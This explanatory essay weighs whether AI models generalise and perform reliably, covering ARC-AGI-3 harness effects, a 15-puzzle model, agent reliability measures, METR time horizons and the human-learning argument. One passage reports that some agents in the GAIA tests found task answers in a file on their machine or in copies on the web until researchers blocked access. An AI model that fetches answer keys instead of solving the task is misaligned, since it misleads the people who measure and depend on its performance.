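François Chollet, who saw no fix for the brittleness of deep learning, designed a series of tests, ARC-AGI, on which memorisation should help little. In the first two versions, the system sees a few examples of a pattern and must infer the rule behind it. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

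The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. People with no preparation could solve every game, while The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1%. The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level it equals

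(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 100 actions where that person needed 10 gets 1% for the level. A low score can therefore hide some success, and even ordinary people don't reach 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Scores then rose fast. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter article about the first result, Alberto half-joked that anyone who extended the line on the chart would expect models to master the test by the end of the year. It took about two months, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scoring 62.7% on one version of the test and 99.9% on another in September 2026. Over the same period, the research organisation METR recorded fast growth in the length of tasks that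 models can complete. A later section compares this growth with the models' reliability.

Astra's two scores came out on the same day and from the same model. The difference lay in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation that runs the test, gives the results for each level of reasoning effort:

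| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to select what to record in its notes and carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record of the game when it grows too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more, and cost less to run, with its reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

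OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

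So part of what looked like an inability to learn new games was a loss of memory between moves. That fits the optimistic view, since the cause and the remedy are both plainly technical. But it also means that comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% exaggerates the progress between the models. In the Standard harness the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain, and better software around the model can't explain it.

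Whether 62.7% or 99.9% is the right figure depends on the target, in the sense used earlier to define robustness. A customer uses the model with its software, so they care about the higher figure. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should also manage in the Standard harness, by choosing its own notes well. Astra is not robust to a change of harness on any reasonable tolerance, since at low effort the change lowers its score by 80 points.

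Software can also raise a score by supplying knowledge that the model lacks. ARC Prize and Duke University gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, a harness handmade for the test. The model scored 97.1% on a game that the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Astra's Provider Adapter result relied on general settings, so the objection to the 97.1% does not apply to it.

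Training may also have improved coverage of the games. ARC-AGI-3 was public before Anthropic finished developing Opus 5, and The Decoder notes that the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. Ilya Sutskever suspects that training aimed at tests is common. Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved much less on those games than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

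Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a single bad game could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 shouldn't have improved on Witness at all if it had only learned the format of ARC-AGI-3, but it should have improved by a similar amount on both if its gains came entirely from better general reasoning. The evidence points to a mixture of coverage and transfer, as it did with pictures.

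Astra came out even later, so the same doubt applies to it. But in the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, which would be hard to do without working out how each game behaves. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation, though it adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### A puzzle with known training data

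Outsiders can't check what Opus 5 or Astra trained on, so it is hard to tell whether such models succeed at a task because their training data covered it or because they can apply what they learned from other tasks. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch on only the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order.

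He wrote each solved puzzle as a string of symbols. The first 16 symbols give the starting board, each later symbol names the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the end. He generated a million random starting boards, had an ordinary algorithm solve them, and trained the model to predict the next symbol in these solutions.

The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests, it made exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. It couldn't have memorised the answers, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. Judged by its performance on a test set, which is the usual standard, it had learned to solve the 15-puzzle.

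Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from completion. It made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability above 97%.

Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million would probably contain no such starting board. The ordinary test set had the same gap, so it did not reveal the problem, just as a test set full of cars on highways would not reveal problems with cars in fields.

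The failure is instructive because the model had, in a way, seen the easy position a million times, since every solution passes through a board that is one move from the end. But in training that position came after a long string of moves, and it almost certainly never appeared written out in the first 16 symbols. A person who knows how to finish the puzzle can do so when handed a board that is one move from the end. The model had learned how to continue solutions, which amounts to solving the puzzle when the starting board is scrambled but not when it is easy.

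Adding some easy boards to the training data would probably fix this particular failure. The model would then get a perfect score on a new test, and an observer who saw only the two scores might conclude that it now understood the puzzle. To check, one would have to test the model on something the new data still left out.

Bhatia's model is tiny and was trained on only one puzzle, so it can't show how often large models fail like this. A model trained on millions of different puzzles, explanations and programs has many more ways to connect an easy board with a hard one. But the demonstration does prove that a model can be nearly perfect on trillions of unseen cases and still fail completely on the simplest ones. Nobody could have used the 99.9% accuracy figure to predict which of these two kinds of case a user would bring.

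### How far coverage can go

Suppose for the moment that there is no transfer at all, and that a system fails on every type of case missing from its training data. Progress then depends on how fast more data shrinks the missing share. A few types of case are usually very common and a great many are rare, so the first data cover a lot and later data cover less and less. Suppose the uncovered share u falls with the amount of data N according to

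u(N) = u₀ × (N/N₀)^(−0.3)

where u₀ is the share left uncovered by the present amount N₀. The exponent is invented for illustration, but the form is reasonable. If the frequency of the k-th most common type is proportional to 1/k^s, the share that random sampling misses falls roughly as N to the power −(1 − 1/s), and s = 1.43 gives −0.3.

Ten times the data then multiplies the uncovered share by 10^(−0.3), which is about a half. If the share is 1% to begin with, it falls to 0.5% with ten times the data, 0.25% with a hundred times and 0.13% with a thousand times. To reach 0.01%, a hundredfold cut, the developers need

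N/N₀ = 100^(1/0.3) ≈ 4.6 million

times as much data. The answer depends heavily on the exponent. If it were −1, a hundred times the data would be enough.

On these assumptions, as with weather forecasts, steady progress would be no sign that the failures would soon be gone.

The calculation changes if a system can transfer what it has learned to uncovered cases. Let q be the proportion of uncovered cases on which the system fails, so that its overall failure rate from this source is u × q. If a better method cuts q from 1 to 0.1, the failure rate falls tenfold. Getting the same reduction from data alone would take about 2,150 times as much. Scale may also lower q, since Rogers and Luccioni cite evidence that larger language models tend to do better than smaller ones with the same training data, even on adversarial tests. The results on LAION-C and Witness suggest that q is well below 1 in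 recent models and falling, though neither gives a figure for q.

The sum also assumes that developers collect data without knowing what is missing. If they do know, they can collect it, as they could with the children's voices that the speech recogniser lacked. Some easy boards would probably help Bhatia's model more than another million random ones. But this kind of success supports the method claim, not the forecast, and it requires somebody to notice the gap.

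An optimist can reply that wide enough coverage is all that most users need. People who buy a camera want it to recognise faces in fog, and don't care whether it does so by transferring what it learned in sunshine or by training on plenty of foggy pictures. Li and colleagues had to invent highly artificial distortions because they thought that the web pictures used to train models probably already included all the realistic ones. If a system is never used on anything outside what its training data covers, its poor transfer does no harm. Ning expects progress on interactive puzzles to follow the same path as programming, where developers first mastered simple benchmarks, then harder and frequently updated ones, and ended up with tools that people use for real work.

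This reply is persuasive where conditions change slowly and a rare mistake does little harm, as in sorting holiday photographs. It is weaker in specialised work. The web may be full of badly lit pictures, but a collection of retinal scans contains hardly any, which was roughly the problem for Google's system in the Thai clinics. Some cases can't be in anyone's data yet. When a new disease appears, the first patients are X-rayed before any labelled examples exist, so a program that relies on having similar examples in its training data will be least reliable for them.

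## Whether reliability keeps pace with ability

The failures described so far mostly arise when a case differs from the training data. An AI system can also fail at a task it completed an hour earlier. Reliability is consistent, predictable success on the same kind of task over repeated runs, and an average score doesn't measure it. Suppose two programs each handle 60% of an airline's refund requests correctly. The first always succeeds on the same 60 requests out of 100, so the airline can learn to pass the remaining 40 to its staff. The second has a 60% chance of success on any given request, and nobody can tell beforehand which attempts will fail.

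Rising benchmark scores are therefore not enough for the forecast. Reliability has to rise too, as a by-product of general progress.

### Fifteen agents, five runs per task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran each model as an agent, which could take actions such as searching the web or changing a database. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because they contain errors such as wrong answer keys.

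Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed the format of the data. After an agent finished a task, the researchers also asked it how confident it was.

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers took the share p of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task and calculated

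(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, scores 1 for consistency of outcomes. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The overall consistency score also reflects whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money in each run. Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Predictability depends on how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

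Their final figures replace those of an earlier preprint, whose formula gave a task zero for outcome consistency unless all five runs agreed, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's website, explains this correction and a second one. Some agents had been able to find the answers to GAIA tasks in a file on the computer they were using or in copies on the web, and the team blocked access to both.

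Overall reliability improved only a little over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The tracker's leaderboard shows how much the components differ:

| Measure | All 15 agents | Four most accurate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7–80.0% | 74.6–80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69–0.87 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 0.81–0.87 |
| Tolerance of tool faults | 0.81–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
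| Tolerance of format changes | 0.82–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Tolerance of rewording | 0.76–0.96 | 0.84–0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 0.80–0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | 0.54–0.75 |

Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their ordinary accuracy when tools failed, but only two did so when the instructions were reworded. This is odd, since a broken tool seems a worse problem than reworded instructions. Rabanser and colleagues caution that the faults and format changes they tested are only a sample of what agents meet in use, so near-perfect scores on them don't show that agents can handle every technical fault.

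A well-calibrated agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, so it succeeds at about 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has improved only on τ-bench. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard succeeded 80% of the time but scored only 0.54 for discrimination. Its confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures, so users couldn't rely on it to refer doubtful cases to a person.

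Larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones, which often matched or beat them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. They also suspect that calibration and safety improved because developers worked on them specifically, although they can't confirm this from outside the companies. If they are right, those gains support the method claim, that present methods are enough, but not the forecast.

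Across the 15 agents on the leaderboard, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, which casts doubt on the researchers' description of their measures as independent of raw accuracy. Part of the correlation comes from the scoring. The predictability score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always claims complete certainty gets a score equal to its accuracy, so its predictability score rises when it succeeds more often.

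The scale also affects how small the improvement looks. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard fails 83% of the time and the most accurate 20%, about a quarter as often. They fall short of perfect reliability by 0.31 and 0.15, so that gap roughly halves. In these data, reliability improves with ability, but more slowly than accuracy does.

### Whether enough ability makes reliability redundant

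Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways. An agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks is much easier to debug and to use safely than one that fails on a different set each time. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. They agree that this holds at perfect accuracy, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but call it "practically vacuous" because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep designing harder tests.

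The objection has some force even before accuracy reaches 100%. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², because the average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average. This minimum is 0.96 at 99% success, 0.81 at 95%, and only 0.36 at 80%. So a high enough success rate ensures high consistency, but an agent can be impressively capable long before it reaches that rate.

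The point about harder tests also matters less to users than to researchers. An airline's refund requests don't get harder when researchers publish a new benchmark, so agents could approach perfect accuracy on those requests while still failing half of the latest test. The airline needs to know how long it takes agents to go from being able to do a fixed kind of task to doing it reliably.

### Time horizons

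METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which predicted success is 80%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. Professionals attempt the tasks first, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

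ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The horizons are the values of t at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%. The human times are less solid than they sound. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's current set have no valid human timing, so METR uses an expert's value for them.

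An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its results were therefore consistent on most tasks of this length, even though its average success rate was only about half.

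*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of how much shorter tasks must be for agents to succeed consistently. On average, the task length at which four runs had a 50% chance of all succeeding was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which a single run had that chance.

### A constant rate of failure

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Anyone who wants a figure has to extrapolate from the success rates that METR can measure.

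The simplest way to do this comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This would happen if a task consisted of many small steps, each with the same chance of an error from which the agent couldn't recover. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work would have a 25% chance of getting through two. In general, the chance of completing a task of length t is

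S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. To find the horizon T_p for any other success rate p, set S(T_p) = p, which gives

T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80% success, ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/693. An agent that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about four minutes.

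Exponential growth can close even this large gap quickly. If every horizon doubles every four months, the 99% horizon will grow 69-fold after log₂(69) ≈ 6.1 doublings, or about two years. Agents would then be 99% reliable on the tasks where they have an even chance of success today, and unreliability would be a lag in progress rather than a barrier to it. Ord estimated about four years for 99%, because he used the seven-month doubling time that METR had measured in early 2025.

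### Testing the lag

The best evidence for this reading comes from METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time doubled every 204 days, nearly the same rate as the length they could complete half the time, which doubled every 207 days. Later models reached 80% success on tasks that earlier models completed only half the time.

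But the 80% horizons in that paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts about three times. The gap was much wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 289 minutes (rounded to 4 hours 50 minutes in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with David Rein of METR). The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

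One model's horizons are too noisy to refute the formula. Particular caution is needed here because Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI systems. If an agent's success rate barely changes over that range, a small error in measuring that rate can move the 80% horizon from near one end of the range to the other.

Ord nonetheless gave up the constant rate. He explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an analysis by Gus Hamilton changed his mind. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull distribution, in which

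S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here, s sets the time scale and k determines whether the failure rate changes as a task goes on. If k is 1, the rate is constant, as in Ord's model, and if k is lower, the rate falls. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6 and changed little as the models improved, while his estimate for people was about 0.37. For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks and less on very short ones, so the 99% horizon is shorter. The table shows how much shorter, and how long each horizon would take to reach today's 50% horizon if all of them doubled every four months.

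| Required success | Horizon at a constant rate, as a share of T₅₀ | Lag | Horizon with k = 0.6, as a share of T₅₀ | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 7 months | 1/6.6 | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 11 months | 1/23 | 18 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 2.0 years | 1/1,160 | 3.4 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 3.1 years | 1/54,000 | 5.2 years |

So the lag to 99% grows by a year and a half, but models still reach 99%. The choice of curve makes a similar difference. Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, but his gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. At four months per doubling, that difference takes about 17 months to make up. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because the data don't favour either curve.

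A falling curve of this kind doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. If an agent had a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half, it would fail 27% of half-hour tasks. Of the longer tasks on which it got through the first four hours, it would fail only 30% in the next four, a period eight times as long as half an hour. The failure rate would seem to fall steeply, but only because the agent fails the hard tasks early. Zhao shows mathematically that METR's curves can't distinguish such a mixture from a real decline, and he finds no evidence of a decline in repeated runs of the same tasks. His work is a single-author preprint, AI assistants did much of the mathematics, and the conclusion depends on assumptions that he says can't be verified from the data. But the mathematical point is an old one in statistics, and Ord had already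 noted it in 2025.

This uncertainty about the cause matters because different causes need different remedies. If errors build up during a task, agents need to get better at noticing and undoing them. If some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, a user could have a reliable agent now by not giving it those tasks.

The lag argument also depends on all failures becoming rarer as tasks get shorter, and some may not. Suppose an agent misunderstands 2% of its instructions, however short the task, and otherwise fails at a constant rate during each task, with that rate halving every four months. Its 80% horizon would be 0.30 of its 50% horizon, close to Ord's 0.32, and both would keep doubling. But it would never have a 99% horizon, because it would fail at least 2% of even the shortest tasks. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50%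 and 80%. That would be wrong for this agent, and its published horizons would not reveal the problem.

No one has shown that agents have such a floor, but there are signs that they might. Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relation on GAIA between a task's difficulty and how well agents coped with rewording and other changes. Agents can misread an instruction even in a short task, so longer horizons don't prove that misreading has become rarer. Bhatia's puzzle model, which failed on boards one move from completion, is an extreme case of failure on tasks that are short for a person. Progress may well lower such a floor, but someone would have to measure it directly to find out.

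Even the 50% horizon has become hard to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. That interval covers nearly four doublings, or about 15 months at the assumed pace. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming still harder to measure.

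METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. Messy work may still come within reach, since horizons there may be growing too, but a date calculated from METR's tasks can't be applied to office work.

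The lag reading therefore has good support at 80% reliability, where METR has measured the trend. At 99% and above, nobody has measured the trend well, so the lag reading is a reasonable guess that could be wrong by years even if no floor exists.

### A ceiling from computational complexity

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language models face a barrier of a different kind. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. In the standard design, it performs roughly N² × d operations to produce each one, where N is the number of tokens it has to read and d is the size of the list of numbers that represents each token. The argument runs as follows:

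1. The number of operations a model performs per token depends on the length of the text and the size of the model, however hard the question is.
2. Some problems need more operations than that. The time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in computer science, proves that allowing substantially more time always makes some new problems solvable.
3. A model that can't perform the necessary operations can't solve every case of such a problem correctly.
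4. Checking an answer can also take too many operations, so a second model can't be relied on to catch the first one's errors.

Therefore language models, and agents built from them, can't reliably do or check tasks beyond a certain complexity.

For example, a model can quickly propose a short route through a list of cities, but every known method of making sure that no shorter one exists takes work that can grow exponentially with the number of cities. If the work doubles with each added city, 100 cities take about 10³⁰ steps, while doubling the length of the prompt gives the model only about four times as many operations per token.

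The premises about computation are sound, but the conclusion about agents doesn't follow from them. The limit applies to what the network calculates for each token. Current models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each extra token adds more operations. Sikka and Sikka reply that the reasoning would still be far too short for the hardest problems. That is true, but many easier problems remain within reach. An agent can also write a program and run it on an ordinary computer, or pass its answer to separate software that checks a calculation or a proof. These calculations happen outside the network, so Sikka and Sikka's proof doesn't cover them. They themselves mention combining language models with more rigorous components as a way round the limitation.

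Tools don't remove the underlying difficulty. An ordinary computer can't check 10³⁰ possibilities, but neither can a person, and nobody calls a logistics manager unreliable for accepting a good route that may not be the shortest. Checkers also work only where somebody can state exactly what a correct answer is, which is easy for a sum but much harder for a reply to an angry passenger's complaint.

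The complexity argument also explains very little of the unreliability in current agents. An agent that succeeds at a task in three runs out of five can evidently perform enough computation to complete it, so the task wasn't beyond its computational ceiling in the two runs that failed.

### How much testing can show

A developer who does build a very reliable system still has to find out that it is reliable, and the number of tests sets a strict limit on this. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If it has in fact run for T hours without failing, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies

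e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Testers need about 300 successes in a row, on separate attempts, to have 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100 tasks. They need about 3,000 to have the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A few runs show very little about an agent's reliability on a single task. An agent that fails a task 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding in all five runs, so it can get a perfect consistency score despite its high failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues can still compare agents because they average over 191 tasks, but five runs are too few to certify an agent for a particular task.

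Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours as an example of how other industries treat safety. By the rule of three, a system would have to run for about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, which would take one machine running continuously about 340,000 years. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

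Software has an advantage here, because developers can run many copies at once. A million copies would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. But the calculation assumes that the hours are independent and that test conditions match those in use. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a million of them could run in ordinary conditions and never encounter a situation in which they would all fail. Any substantial update to the model also produces a new system, so the count has to start again.

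Engineers can reduce the testing burden by using two systems that must both fail before anything terrible happens. If each fails about once in 32,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testers can check each system separately in about 95,000 hours, which 100 machines would complete in under six weeks. The benefit depends almost entirely on the failures being independent. Two models trained on much the same text may make the same error on an unusual instruction, and then the second adds little protection.

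The rule of three limits what testers can know from watching a system run, so it doesn't count against the possibility claim. A system could meet the aviation target even if no one could prove it by testing alone. Most work needs far less testing, though how rare failures must be depends on the stakes and on who decides. A company that can accept one wrong invoice in 1,000 could check 3,000 invoices in a few weeks, but the result would apply to next month's invoices only if they resemble the ones it checked.

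## The argument from human learning

Andrew Ng's example of a radiologist who can still read the X-rays at an older hospital gives optimists an argument, since whatever people can do must be possible. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview, Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, why people learn so much better than models. Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" but that this can probably be fixed, and he called the human example "a proof that it can be done."

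Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. People generalise robustly from little data.
2. A human brain is a physical system.
3. Whatever one physical system does, engineers could build another to do.

Therefore engineers could build a machine that generalises robustly from little data.

Someone who thinks the mind is more than the brain may reject the second premise, but would then have to explain why reading an X-ray depends on the non-physical part of the mind. The other two premises need more scrutiny.

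### How much language a child hears

The data that people and models learn from is easiest to compare for language, because we can count words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition to train models on a child-sized amount of text, puts a child's exposure at 2 to 7 million words a year. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives an approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million words by age three. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate for students, and *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) gives figures for two language models.

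| Learner | Language received |
|---|---|
| Child by age three | at most about 30–40 million words |
| Child by age 12 | 24–84 million words |
| Average college-aged person | about 350 million words |
| GPT-2 | about 8 billion tokens |
| LLaMA-3.2-3b | about 9 trillion tokens |

A person who heard 30,000 words a day would need about 820,000 years to hear as much as the last model read. That rate is 11 million words a year, well above the BabyLM range, so the human estimates don't agree very well. But at roughly 1.3 tokens per word, the model received about 20,000 times as many words as the student.

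A model needs a lot of text to learn even modest skills. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that Pythia-160m, a small model, scored 74% on a grammar test after training on the equivalent of 230 billion words. Guessing would score about 50%. A child has encountered about 100 million words by age 13.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in one way, because a child gets far more than words. Someone says "dog" while the dog is in the room, and the child can point at it and ask. *Reading Without a Reader* calls its own comparison illustrative for this reason. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models that learned only from transcripts of what individual children heard. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar but less on meaning and knowledge of the world, as one would expect if children learn much of that from seeing and doing things.

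The model also learns far more than the child, including several languages and a good deal of law and medicine. Sutskever accepts that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model, but thinks teenagers know what they know "much more deeply" and avoid mistakes that models make.

Frank's own question was whether children get better at using what they hear. He analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say, at ages from 8 to 36 months, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow with age t as

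odds ∝ t^κ

If κ is 1, the odds that a child says a word double when the child's age doubles, as if every word heard counted equally. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. If a one-year-old has a one in a thousand chance of saying a word, the same child then has about a 60% chance of saying it at two.

Frank also trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ was about 1. The models learned much less from similar speech than children did, though they had no access to the setting in which it was spoken. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and they can use words they know to work out new ones, but Frank can't say how much each of these contributes. The data on children rely on parents' reports of what a child says, so part of the acceleration may come from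 better pronunciation. GPT-2 is an old design, and its slow learning doesn't show that every language model learns this way.

Learning from little data and being robust are different abilities. A child may learn the word "ibex" on one visit to the zoo and then use it for every animal with horns. The argument from human learning matters to a hospital that wants a program to read X-rays from any scanner because it bears on robustness, and the hospital won't much mind if the program needed a million times as many images as a medical student.

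### What evolution supplied

Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the child's brain. If that history was equivalent to a vast training run, counting only the words a child hears leaves out most of the child's training data.

Sutskever accepts this for sight, hearing and movement. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has pointed out that people learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever replies that they start with excellent vision. He thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his life until then in his parents' house.

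Sutskever doesn't think evolution explains why people are good at learning mathematics and programming. Our distant ancestors didn't write code, so natural selection can't have prepared people for it specifically. He concludes that if people also learn these subjects quickly and reliably, they "might have just better machine learning, period." Patel notes that models already outperform the average person in both subjects, but he and Sutskever agree that people are still better at learning them.

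This answer is good but not decisive, because a new skill can draw on old abilities. A programmer needs language, planning and an understanding of cause and effect, and evolution could have shaped all three. People also invented programming languages and mathematical notation to suit human minds, and teachers have had centuries to discover which explanations work.

One of Sutskever's own examples also counts against this argument. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve small puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that evolution built in emotions that help people judge how well they are doing, and he thinks a similar sense lets a learner driver improve without a teacher. A student who feels that a proof is going nowhere may be relying on the same inherited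 sense.

Children can't have inherited much detail from evolution, though. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while nine trillion tokens of text would take up thousands of times as much. Whatever children inherit must be more like a good way of learning than a library of examples, though it may still have taken evolution a very long search to find.

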